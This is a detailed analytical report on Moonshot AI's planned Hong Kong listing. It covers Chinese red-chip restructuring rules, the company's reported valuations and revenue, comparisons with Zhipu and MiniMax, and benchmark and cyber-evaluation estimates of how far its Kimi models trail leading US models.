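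Companies with VIE contracts found it hardest to get clearance. Caixin reported that only 28 of the 470 overseas listings the CSRC had cleared under the 2023 rules by mid-April used these contracts, and that their clearance took 475 days, compared with 252 or 190 for other structures. The CSRC cleared one such company in February, the design-software company Manycore Tech, and none in the next two months. The rules may have become stricter since then. China Law & Practice reported in a headline, apparently in late 2026, that law firms had told red-chip companies incorporated after 2023 that they could not list overseas.

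### Momenta's exception

The CSRC cleared Momenta, which develops self-driving technology, in mid-June even though it had kept its Cayman Islands parent. Momenta had reportedly applied confidentially in Hong Kong in late March, just after the CSRC confirmed the new guidance. It passed its Hong Kong hearing on 23 June. Qi (2026), in *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*, noted that the CSRC had not cleared a company with a similar structure for more than four months.

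The CSRC is therefore deciding case by case. Lawyers told the Financial Times that a company can appeal to keep its offshore structure, but needs a strong commercial reason beyond easier fundraising. It isn't clear what Momenta's reason was. The company had turned to Hong Kong after a setback with a US listing, so the regulator may already have known its structure well. That would also help explain why the review took under three months.

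Moonshot had asked for an exemption too. By the time it wrote to shareholders in May, its chances looked slim, CnTechPost reported, citing Bloomberg. Moonshot relied on VIE contracts, the kind of red chip that the CSRC was least willing to clear. Momenta had an easier case to make if it owns its mainland business through shares, so the Momenta decision in June does not necessarily mean that Moonshot gave up too early.

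Moonshot had another reason to move. State-backed investors need extra approvals to put money into an offshore company, which was partly why StepFun, another Chinese AI developer, started restructuring before Moonshot did, according to Caixin. Moonshot took its first state money in May, the same month it told shareholders about its own restructuring.

### Investor protection or control

The CSRC presents the tightening as investor protection. It told the press in March that it wanted to curb "low-quality" listings, after US regulators had stepped up investigations of accounting fraud and share manipulation at small Chinese companies. A mainland company is easier to inspect than a red chip, whose investors own shares in an offshore company that may control its Chinese business only by contract. US senators had also complained about this structure.

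There is some evidence for a tax motive. On 17 April the CSRC asked two red-chip applicants, Frontera Therapeutics and Big Pizza, about the prices and tax payments in their restructurings, Caixin reports. The CSRC also asked about "round-trip" investment, in which mainland money leaves the country and returns as foreign capital.

Many lawyers and bankers think Beijing mainly wants control over strategic companies. They point to Manus, an AI start-up whose team moved from China to Singapore. In late December 2025, Meta announced a deal to buy Manus for $2 billion, but Beijing later blocked it and ordered the companies to undo it. Advisers told ION Analytics that officials want to keep AI data, models and computing onshore, and may want to discourage American funds from investing in such companies.

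The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, was concerned that red chips spent their listing proceeds with too little oversight, and this prompted the guidance, according to three people quoted in *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story published by Khaleej Times. Bankers and lawyers told the Financial Times that the NDRC, which reviewed the Manus deal, could block some red-chip listings itself.

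Control over strategic technology can't be the whole explanation. The fast-food chain Home Original Chicken also rushed to dismantle its structure, and its business has no obvious connection to national security. Momenta doesn't fit well either, since self-driving cars collect a lot of data about Chinese roads. A general wish among regulators to see who owns companies and where their money goes better explains the range of businesses. Manus probably explains why the policy became urgent and why AI companies get particular attention. The evidence for the control motive comes mostly from unnamed advisers, but a regulator that wanted to keep American money out of Chinese AI would have little reason to announce it.

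### Taking the old structure apart

Moonshot told shareholders in a May email that it would begin dismantling its red-chip structure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Lawyers have described how companies usually do this, but only parts of Moonshot's process have been publicly documented.

A company normally starts by getting its investors to agree, according to a Conventus Law guide to these restructurings. The funds have a strong position because their contracts often let them demand their money back if the company doesn't list by a set date. Caixin reported that Moonshot would have to renegotiate such redemption rights. But the funds need a listing to sell their shares, so they have little to gain from blocking one. Moonshot asked the funds for consent in a July resolution, and none has publicly objected.

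The company then chooses which mainland entity will list. If it used a VIE structure, it usually chooses the licence-holding company, because that company has the operating history regulators want to see. This is the best-documented step for Moonshot, because the public register records its Beijing company's conversion in July.

Companies then move their investors' stakes onshore, typically by sending money in a circle. In the earlier example, the Singapore fund's mainland affiliate would pay for 40 percent of Li's licence-holding company. That company would use the cash to buy the old subsidiary from its offshore owner, and the Cayman company would spend the proceeds buying back the fund's original shares. The fund would end up with its money back and the same 40 percent, now held on the mainland. Companies sometimes need a bridge loan to start the circle. They also cancel the VIE contracts.

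Stakes held by foreign funds without a mainland affiliate are harder to move, and these funds may have to sell if the business is in a restricted industry. Moonshot planned a joint venture, a mainland company with Chinese and foreign shareholders, so that its dollar funds could remain invested, according to CnTechPost. The venture's terms are not public and may depend on whether regulators apply the telecoms ownership limit to chatbots, which Caixin describes as a grey area. It is also not known whether Moonshot would have to convert its dollar funding rounds into renminbi, a question TNW raised.

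Moving the shares can produce a large tax bill. Caixin lists a 10 percent withholding tax, a possible 10 percent tax on indirect transfers and 20 percent income tax for founders. At 10 percent, an offshore investor with a taxable gain of $1 billion would owe $100 million, even without selling anything to an outsider. Han Kun (2023) found little room to defer the tax when overseas-listed groups move a business to the mainland for a separate listing. It noted that the parties often choose a "relatively friendly" price for the transfer, since a lower price reduces the taxable gain. Moonshot had good reason to fix its transfer prices early, because investors valued it at about $20 billion in May and $50 billion in August. It has not published its tax bill.

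Staff options also need replacing, because an option to buy shares in the Cayman parent is worth little once that company no longer owns the business. Employees normally get new rights in the mainland company, which can involve a new share plan and foreign-exchange paperwork. How Moonshot has handled its employees' options is not public. Advisers warned in Particle.news' *CSRC Restricts Red‑Chip Hong Kong IPOs* that founders may also lose some freedom to give themselves extra votes.

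Existing shareholders in a mainland company must usually hold their shares for 12 months after it lists, and foreign funds then face China's exchange controls when they take their money out. Zhipu's lock-up ends in January 2027, a year after its listing, according to KrASIA. If Moonshot lists in March 2027, its early backers would probably have to wait until March 2028 to sell. They are still better off than investors in H-share companies were before a reform known as "full circulation". Those investors had trouble selling their original shares even after a listing, Han Kun's lawyers wrote in 2022.

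Caixin estimates that a full unwinding takes six to 12 months. Moonshot reportedly applied in Hong Kong about three and a half months after its email to shareholders and was still reorganising in mid-November. It probably first converted the company that will list, and left some of the other work until after the application. If so, Reuters is right about the change of legal home, even though the whole restructuring was not finished when Moonshot filed.

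### A second listing in Shanghai

As a mainland company, Moonshot can also apply to sell A shares, which trade in renminbi on mainland exchanges. It would then have H shares in Hong Kong and A shares in Shanghai.

A company doesn't have to be incorporated on the mainland to list there. China's rules allow some red chips to list at home, as the chipmaker SMIC has done, but they need a much higher market value and revenue than domestic companies do, according to Conventus Law. Red chips can also use Chinese depositary receipts, certificates that trade on the mainland and represent shares in an offshore company, though few have managed to, according to *Introducing Chinese depositary receipts to accommodate red-chips*.

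Moonshot's two listed rivals show both approaches. Zhipu, already a mainland company, made its Hong Kong debut and then began preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. MiniMax, which had listed through a Cayman company, signed an agreement in late May 2026 to prepare for a mainland IPO, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*. MiniMax was worth about $33.6 billion by then, so the higher minimums may be less of an obstacle for it than for most red chips. Moonshot's restructuring should let it follow Zhipu's simpler route.

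All three companies need money for computing. MiniMax had an adjusted loss of 1.92 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 539 million, and one share sale won't cover losses like that for long. Conventus Law writes that listing on a second exchange brings in mainland investors, who often pay more for technology shares than investors abroad do.

China's "national champions" also usually list first on the mainland, while large internet companies prefer Hong Kong, according to Fortune (2026). The memory-chip maker CXMT raised $8 billion in its STAR Market IPO in July. Moonshot could be seen as either kind of company, since it runs a consumer chatbot and develops a technology that Beijing considers strategic.

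Official policy has moved in Moonshot's favour. On 3 August the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised support for Hong Kong-listed companies that want to sell shares on the mainland, according to Caixin's *China Backs Hong Kong Firms for Mainland Listings* (2026). But China Law & Practice reported in November that China had asked banks to pause IPOs because share prices were falling. If the request covers the STAR Market, Moonshot's second listing could be long delayed, and if it extends to Hong Kong, the first could be delayed too.

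## The valuation and the revenue behind it

The $50 billion valuation in the September reports came from Moonshot's talks with private investors. The company's shares have not yet traded on a stock market. News reports have often confused the valuation with similar-sounding figures.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in a funding round that closed in late July 2026. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* reports a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion, which is what the company and its new investors agreed it was worth before they paid anything in. Adding the money raised gives a post-money valuation of $35 billion, which Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reported on 29 July. The new investors therefore bought a tenth of Moonshot.

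The $45.2 billion in that headline is the same US$35 billion converted to Singapore dollars. In October, Kitson gave the valuation for the same summer round as $31.5 billion, which is the pre-money figure. Wallstreetcn wrote that the company's value had risen more than twelvefold in six months, but that compares the $4.3 billion valuation of December 2025 with the $50 billion Moonshot was only seeking. The valuation rose about eightfold between the two completed rounds.

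A company has a market value only once it has listed. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. A private valuation is calculated in a similar way, but it uses the price that a few investors paid for one batch of new shares. Those shares often carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as the redemption rights of some Moonshot investors. The right to a refund makes a share worth more, so applying that share's price to every share, including those of the founders and staff, probably overstates the company's value.

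### How much of the company Moonshot would sell

If Moonshot sells $3 billion of new shares at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, the company will be worth $53 billion and the buyers will own 3/53 of it, or 5.7 percent. If it sells $5 billion, they will own 5/55, or 9.1 percent. An investor with 10 percent before the IPO would have 9.4 percent after it in the first case and 9.1 percent in the second. At a pre-money valuation of $35 billion, selling $5 billion of new shares would give the buyers 12.5 percent of the company.

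Both 5.7 and 9.1 percent are below Hong Kong's usual minimum public float, the part of a company that outsiders must hold when it lists. Under rules the exchange introduced in August 2025, a company of Moonshot's size generally needs a float of at least 10 percent, which would be more than $5 billion of shares.

Moonshot would not have to sell that much, though, because the float can include shares that outside investors already own. A venture fund with a stake of a few percent normally counts as an outsider. Directors don't count, nor do shareholders with 10 percent or more, which may exclude Alibaba. In an H-share listing only H shares count, so Moonshot would probably need to convert some of its backers' shares into H shares. If it raised $3 billion, it would have to convert shares equal to another 4.3 percent of the company.

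### From $4.3 billion to $50 billion

Moonshot's valuation grew slowly at first. It was $2.5 billion in February 2024 and about $3.3 billion that summer, according to Sacra. At the end of 2025, TechNode (2025) reported a $500 million round at a $4.3 billion valuation, including $150 million from IDG Capital. Less than two months later, CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026) reported a valuation more than twice as high.

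The $20 billion round is harder to date. Reports of it appeared on 6 May, but according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026), it was still about to close on 8 June. On 30 June, *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reported that it had just closed and that the next round had already begun.

| Date | Reported valuation | Money | Source |
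|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $4.3 billion, post-money | $500 million raised | TechNode, Wallstreetcn |
| February 2026 | More than $10 billion | More than $700 million raised | CnTechPost, China Daily |
| March 2026 | About $18 billion, sought | Up to $1 billion sought | China Daily, citing Bloomberg |
| May to June 2026 | $20 billion, post-money | $2 billion raised | Bloomberg, Sacra |
| 8 June 2026 | $30 billion, sought | Up to $2 billion sought | Bloomberg |
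| 30 June 2026 | $31.5 billion, pre-money | $1 billion to $2 billion sought | 李, KrASIA |
| 29 July 2026 | $35 billion, post-money | $3.5 billion raised | Bloomberg |
| 2 September 2026 | $50 billion, pre-money, sought | Not disclosed | LatePost |
| October 2026 | About $50 billion, reportedly closed | Not disclosed | Sacra |

The completed rounds from February to July total more than $6 billion, above the highest figure reported for the IPO. Yang Zhilin told staff in December that private investors could supply more money than the stock market, and he was right, at least for the following seven months. Moonshot already had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash when he said this, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026).

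Whether the $50 billion round closed is less certain, but it probably did, more than a month late. Moonshot told investors that the round would close on 27 August, KrASIA reported. LatePost described it as still under way on 2 September, and so did China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) a day later. Sacra writes that the round reportedly closed in October, and in the first week of that month both Euronews and Kitson treated the valuation as settled.

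Moonshot has not confirmed this, and the amount raised is not public. KrASIA and LatePost both reported a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, so any money raised in the round would be added to that figure before the IPO. If the round brought in $3 billion, for instance, Moonshot would start its IPO at $53 billion, and selling $5 billion of new shares would give buyers 8.6 percent of the company.

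### Annual recurring revenue

Moonshot has published no accounts, so investors outside the funding rounds have to judge its valuation by its annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription and usage income scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $25 million in a month has an ARR of $300 million, even if it has never earned $300 million in total.

Moonshot's ARR passed $100 million in early March 2026 and $200 million in April, according to Wang Xinyu, a partner at the investment firm Meituan Longzhu, cited in TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). The Shanghai Securities News item in 华尔街见闻's *ARR破3亿美元 月之暗面估值增至315亿美元* dates the $200 million to May instead. ARR passed $300 million in mid-June. In September, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had told investors its August ARR was above $1 billion and that it was aiming for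 $2 billion by the end of the year (relayed in 杨, 2026, *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*).

Most of these figures come from Moonshot's own talks with investors. 李 writes that the company disclosed the June figure while raising money. Wang's firm had led the $20 billion round, so the firm gained from a higher valuation. No auditor has publicly confirmed the figures, though they may well be accurate, since misleading investors just before an IPO would be a serious legal risk.

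It is also somewhat unclear what they include. LatePost points out that Chinese AI companies use "ARR" in two senses. The older one, from the software industry, covers only subscriptions, which bring in steady monthly income and make the next year's income fairly predictable. In the newer one, a company extrapolates all its recent income, including API use and one-off projects, to a full year.

Moonshot's ARR is probably closer to the newer sense. According to 李, the API brought in more than 70 percent of Moonshot's revenue in June. API income varies with use. A developer who spends $10,000 on Kimi in August adds $120,000 to the ARR and can move to another model in September.

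The launch of K3 makes the summer figures especially hard to interpret. One person told Bloomberg in late July that daily sales had risen at least sixfold since the launch. If all of Moonshot's revenue had risen sixfold and stayed at that level, its ARR would have reached about $1.8 billion in August. The reported figure was a little over $1 billion, so either sales fell back or the sixfold rise applied to only part of the business. Moonshot also couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay. On 19 July it stopped taking new users and reserved its computing capacity for existing subscribers, according to 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*.

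On 18 July, about two days after K3 launched, the company's president, Zhang Yutong, said that ARR from businesses had grown severalfold since the launch. As KrASIA noted, she gave neither an amount nor a measurement period, so her statement does little to support the valuation.

ARR is also far higher than revenue when a company grows this fast. If Moonshot's reported figures are right, it took in only about $70 million from March to June, although its ARR was $300 million at the end of that period. If its ARR then grew steadily to its $2 billion target in December, its revenue for the whole of 2026 would be roughly $750 million. By these rough estimates, the revenue in the prospectus may look much smaller than the ARR.

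The $50 billion valuation is about 167 times the June ARR, 50 times the August figure and 25 times the December target. When Moonshot began asking for $50 billion in July, the June figure was the latest one reported, so investors were mostly paying for growth that hadn't happened yet. Much of that growth seems to have happened by August. The multiple of 50 is now more useful, though it is based on a single month soon after a popular launch.

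### What Zhipu's and MiniMax's accounts suggest

Zhipu and MiniMax sell products similar to Moonshot's and have to publish accounts, so those accounts are the best available guide to what Moonshot's prospectus may contain. Both companies listed in January 2026 at a small fraction of Moonshot's current valuation.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in the IPO | $560 million | $619 million |
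| Value at the offer price | About $6.6 billion | About $6.5 billion |
| Market value, mid-January 2026 | $13 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Market value, mid-February 2026 | $29 billion | About $34 billion |
| Latest reported market value | $66 billion (September) | $33.6 billion (late May) |
| Revenue, 2024 | 312 million yuan (about $43 million) | $30.5 million |
| Net loss, 2024 | 2.96 billion yuan (about $410 million) | $465 million |
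| Gross margin, 2024 | About 56 percent | About 12 percent |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan (about $142 million) | $117 million |
| ARR, August 2026 | $1.6 billion | More than $800 million |

The sums raised and the January market values come from SiliconANGLE (2026), the February values from CnTechPost, and Zhipu's September value from China Money Network. LatePost took the 2026 revenue and ARR from the companies' results and investor calls. The 2024 figures come from the companies' prospectuses.

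Zhipu's August ARR was more than five times its annualized first-half revenue, and MiniMax's was more than three times. Both companies may have grown very quickly over the summer, but LatePost notes that neither has clearly explained how it calculates ARR. Their next accounts will show how much of that ARR turned into revenue.

Zhipu's market value in early September was about 41 times its August ARR. By that measure, Moonshot's private investors paid somewhat more than stock market investors were paying for Zhipu, its closest listed rival, even though Moonshot's investors could not sell their shares on an exchange. DeepSeek's valuation was even higher relative to its revenue. Private investors valued it at around $74 billion, and The Information reported revenue of about 475 million yuan, or $71 million, in the first seven months of the year. At that pace, the valuation is about 600 times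 annual revenue.

Investors know least about Moonshot's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. For a company selling AI models online, the main direct cost is the computing needed to answer customers. Zhipu and MiniMax had very different margins in 2024, partly because Zhipu earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems, while MiniMax relied mostly on consumer apps. Moonshot earns most of its revenue from its API, so neither company is a close comparison. But MiniMax's margin rose to about 23 percent in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that a low margin can improve as a company grows.

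Both companies lost many times their revenue in 2024, but part of MiniMax's loss was an accounting charge rather than spending. Its investors could ask the company to buy back their shares, so MiniMax recorded those shares as a debt, which grew as the company's value rose. Excluding that charge and some other items, its 2024 loss falls from $465 million to about $244 million. Moonshot's value has risen much faster. If it accounts for its investors' shares in the same way, its first published loss could reach billions of dollars even if it spent far less. The adjusted loss and the cash flow statement would then be better guides to its spending.

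Hong Kong does not normally accept a prospectus whose latest accounts are more than six months old. If Moonshot publishes one in March 2027, its accounts will have to run to at least September 2026. They should therefore cover the weeks after K3's launch and show whether the new customers brought in more money than their computing cost.

### The case for $50 billion

Moonshot's growth is the main argument for its valuation. If the reported figures are right, its ARR rose tenfold between early March and August. Sacra reports that overseas revenue overtook domestic revenue in February and that more than 70 percent of new users after K3's launch were outside China. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said in June that API revenue and the number of paying users overseas had each grown by 400 percent. 李's account of the speech gives no starting date for either figure, so the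 growth rates are hard to interpret.

K3's reception is the second part of the case. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told reporters that early results put K3 level with the best American models, especially in coding. KrASIA, adapting an article by IPO Zaozhidao, argues that K3 also showed pricing power, because Moonshot sold out of subscriptions within 48 hours while charging API customers nearly four times as much for output as it had for K2.6. This is fair evidence of strong demand, but selling out also shows that Moonshot had little capacity.

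Licence fees could make the growth more profitable. Companies that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million over 12 months, and Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. The cloud companies would pay for the computing, so Moonshot would keep most of its share as profit. Sacra says Moonshot has signed such agreements with smaller platforms, but Sacra treats the 30 percent as an opening position in the talks with the large ones.

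Scarcity also supports the valuation, since stock market investors have had few chances to buy shares in companies that mainly develop large language models. Bloomberg reported in March that Moonshot was benefiting from investors' growing appetite for Zhipu and MiniMax. This advantage may not last. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* that DeepSeek was aiming to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027, and that OpenAI and Anthropic also had IPOs pending. Euronews reported that DeepSeek was also raising 80 billion to 100 billion yuan privately in October. That is at least twice the largest amount Moonshot has reportedly sought from its IPO, and some of it will come from the same investors.

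Some of the buyers may have had aims other than profit. KrASIA reports that China's National AI Industry Investment Fund was said to be among the lead investors in July. A state fund may accept a higher price for a company it considers strategic, so its investment is weaker evidence that $50 billion is a good commercial price.

### The case against it

LatePost's main concern is the cost of computing. A traditional software company spends very little to serve each additional customer, but every answer from K3 uses computing power, so Moonshot's costs rise with its sales. A better model can also attract more work than the company has chips for. An unnamed technology investor quoted by Wallstreetcn thought K3 had proved Moonshot's technical ability but had not yet fully proved that the company could run the model economically or build a business on it. In *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with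 a double raise*, Dina (2026) called open-weight AI "a hard way to make money".

In a 钛媒体 essay, the commentary account 新立场Pro asks why a company with $300 million in ARR was still chasing investors. The essay appeared on 4 September, about a week before the $1 billion figure became public, so its title understates Moonshot's sales, but the question is still a good one. A company that raises more than $6 billion in seven months and then plans an IPO expects to spend a great deal, although it may have raised some of the money as a reserve while investors were keen.

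Sacra objects that customers can leave quickly. Kimi's monthly users fell by 55 percent, from more than 20 million to about 9 million, by the end of 2025 as people moved to DeepSeek. K3 led its rivals on some tests in July, but newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have since overtaken it. Moonshot risks losing customers to the next good model before it earns back the cost of training its last one.

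Moonshot released a new model about every three months in 2026 and has already replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro, so it doesn't depend entirely on K3. But it has to keep producing models that customers prefer, and each one costs money to train. Business customers may be more likely to stay if they have built their work around its applications, such as Kimi Code or Kimi Work.

Zhipu's share price will probably influence Moonshot's IPO price more than any of these arguments, because investors can buy Zhipu instead. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) put Zhipu's value at $80 billion in early June. By early September, it had fallen to about $66 billion. Zhipu's early investors can start selling in January 2027, and KrASIA warns that this could lower the price investors will pay for similar companies. If Moonshot keeps to the reported timetable, it will set its IPO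 price only weeks later.

Moonshot's IPO investors would also start from a less favourable position than Zhipu's did. Zhipu sold its shares at a valuation of about $6.6 billion, before most of the rise in its value. Moonshot's value has already risen by a similar multiple while the company was private.

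## How far Kimi trails the leading US models

Part of Moonshot's $50 billion valuation rests on K3's reputation as a Chinese model that had almost caught up with the best American ones. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) said on 19 July that K3 had "matched US frontier labs" and sped up the IPO. Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* said the model had "upended industry perceptions of China's burgeoning capabilities".

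In October, China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) mentioned the planned listing and gave two estimates of the gap between the best US and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about 3 percent. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March and called it "effectively closed".

Some of these claims are less precise than they sound. Later in her article, Stanciuc wrote only that K3 matched or beat the top US models on several tests. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks", which might mean that the gap would shrink soon or that it would shrink to a few weeks. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that K3 had been available for only hours and that early tests might overstate how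 reliably it did real work.

### What "the gap" can mean

A gap in scores is the difference between two models' results on the same test. A gap in time is the delay between the release of a US model with a certain ability and the release of a Chinese model that matches it.

The score gap and the delay can change separately. When Anthropic releases a better model, Kimi's score gap widens immediately, but its delay doesn't change, because the delay is counted from the date US models first reached Kimi's level. If nobody releases a model for a month, the score gap stays the same and the delay grows by a month.

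Neither measure directly shows how well a model does a job. Many test questions are short and have one right answer, while office work involves messy files, vague instructions and hours of effort. Some newer tests imitate this work, and Kimi's results on them are mixed.

Public comparisons also leave out models that US labs have built but not released. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, noted that the July rankings excluded Anthropic's Mythos model for this reason. Google gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, two weeks before the public could use it. Moonshot must also finish its models before it releases them, so the private gap isn't necessarily wider than the public one. But Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos suggests that the private gap was wider in July.

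### K3's results in July

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) independently placed K3 third, as Moonshot had, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that Sol scored 59 and that the top three models were within three points of each other, so Fable 5 must have scored about 60.

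The firm combines each model's results on a set of tests, nine of them in July, into one score. In the version it introduced in October, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. The coding quarter is split between FrontierCode 2.0, which counts for 15 percent of the total, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for 10 percent. A 10-point gain on FrontierCode therefore adds 1.5 points to a model's score on the index.

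K3's combined score on a test of factual knowledge was higher than that of its predecessor, K2.6, which hides a rise in hallucination. K3 answered 46 percent of questions correctly, up from 33 percent for K2.6. But its hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know, rose from 39 to 51 percent.

K3 did well on tests that imitate office work. In one of them, AA-Briefcase, a model receives thousands of input files and must produce spreadsheets, presentations and designs. The questions are private, so developers can't prepare for them. Artificial Analysis reported that K3 met 51 percent of the marking criteria, compared with 56 percent for Fable 5 and about 42 percent for Sol. K3 was weaker on presentation and slow, averaging 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

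On GDPval-AA, another work test, K3 had an Elo rating of 1668 and Fable 5 had 1760. Elo ratings are calculated from the results of head-to-head comparisons. By the standard formula, a 92-point lead means that Fable 5 would win about 63 of 100 comparisons with K3.

### Turning scores into months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated how long the major open-weight releases since 2024 lagged behind closed models. He used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score, then counted the days between that model's release and the release of the open model's weights.

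Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was the first closed model to reach that level. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the model was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The initial delay would be 52 days if counted from 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API. That date is more relevant for a business that only wants to buy access.

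A small difference in score can also change the lag considerably, because the best score among closed models rises in jumps. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo scored 323, only 14 points below K3.1 Pro, but its lag on 3 December was 177 days, 84 days longer than K3.1 Pro's.

By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind the leading US models when its weights came out on 27 July, which put it level with the US models of late April. That fits Artificial Analysis' description of K3 as comparable to GPT-5.5, a model from April. K3 was still third in the world in July, despite being three months behind, because very few models had passed that level in the meantime.

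### K3.1 Pro and a change of tests

US companies widened their lead again after July. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes two months in which Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. By late October, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind on the Intelligence Index.

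K3.1 Pro cut that gap to three points. It scored 55, fourth in the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. Willison (2026) noted on launch day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. China Daily reported that Moonshot made the new model by training K3 further, without making it larger, and that it scored 11 points higher than K3.

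K3 scored 44 on the October version of the index, down from 57 in July. The score fell because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, not because K3 got worse, so the two scores can't be compared.

Four days after K3.1 Pro's launch, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index again. It removed three, added two and revised three more, and 60 percent of the index now depended on private questions or answers. The new version, version 5, gave K3.1 Pro 46 points and Opus 5.5 58, which returned the gap to 12 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra went from two points behind K3.1 Pro to 11 ahead.

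Moonshot's own results for K3.1 Pro look closer to those on the older version. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical computing tasks, the company reported 65.7 percent, against 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) also reported allegations about paid influencers around the launch. Paid praise would be a reason to discount enthusiasm on social media but would not change Artificial Analysis' scores.

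### A longer delay in cybersecurity

Kimi has trailed further in cybersecurity. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest publicly released US models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

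In a second test, the models had to turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 failed to achieve the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in an average of 20. The agencies had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

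In October, Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores used for the estimate. The best open-weight model scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4, a March model that scored 157, and GPT-5.5, an April model that scored 162. The estimate is the time from those two models to October.

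That open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and Epoch published its estimate a week before K3.1 Pro came out. Reports that apply the six-to-seven-month figure to Kimi are therefore using another company's result. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

On 8 December, Britain's AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Neither completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, which dates from June.

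This is a strong result for a model that Moonshot had deliberately limited. The company told China Daily that it had removed cybersecurity material from parts of the training, and that this lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists lower, general estimates by date. In May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its broad index of ability. At about the same time, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a range of four to seven months for cybersecurity.

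| Source and date | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
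| Raschka, for July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Leading models | Furniture assembly, from photos | About 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

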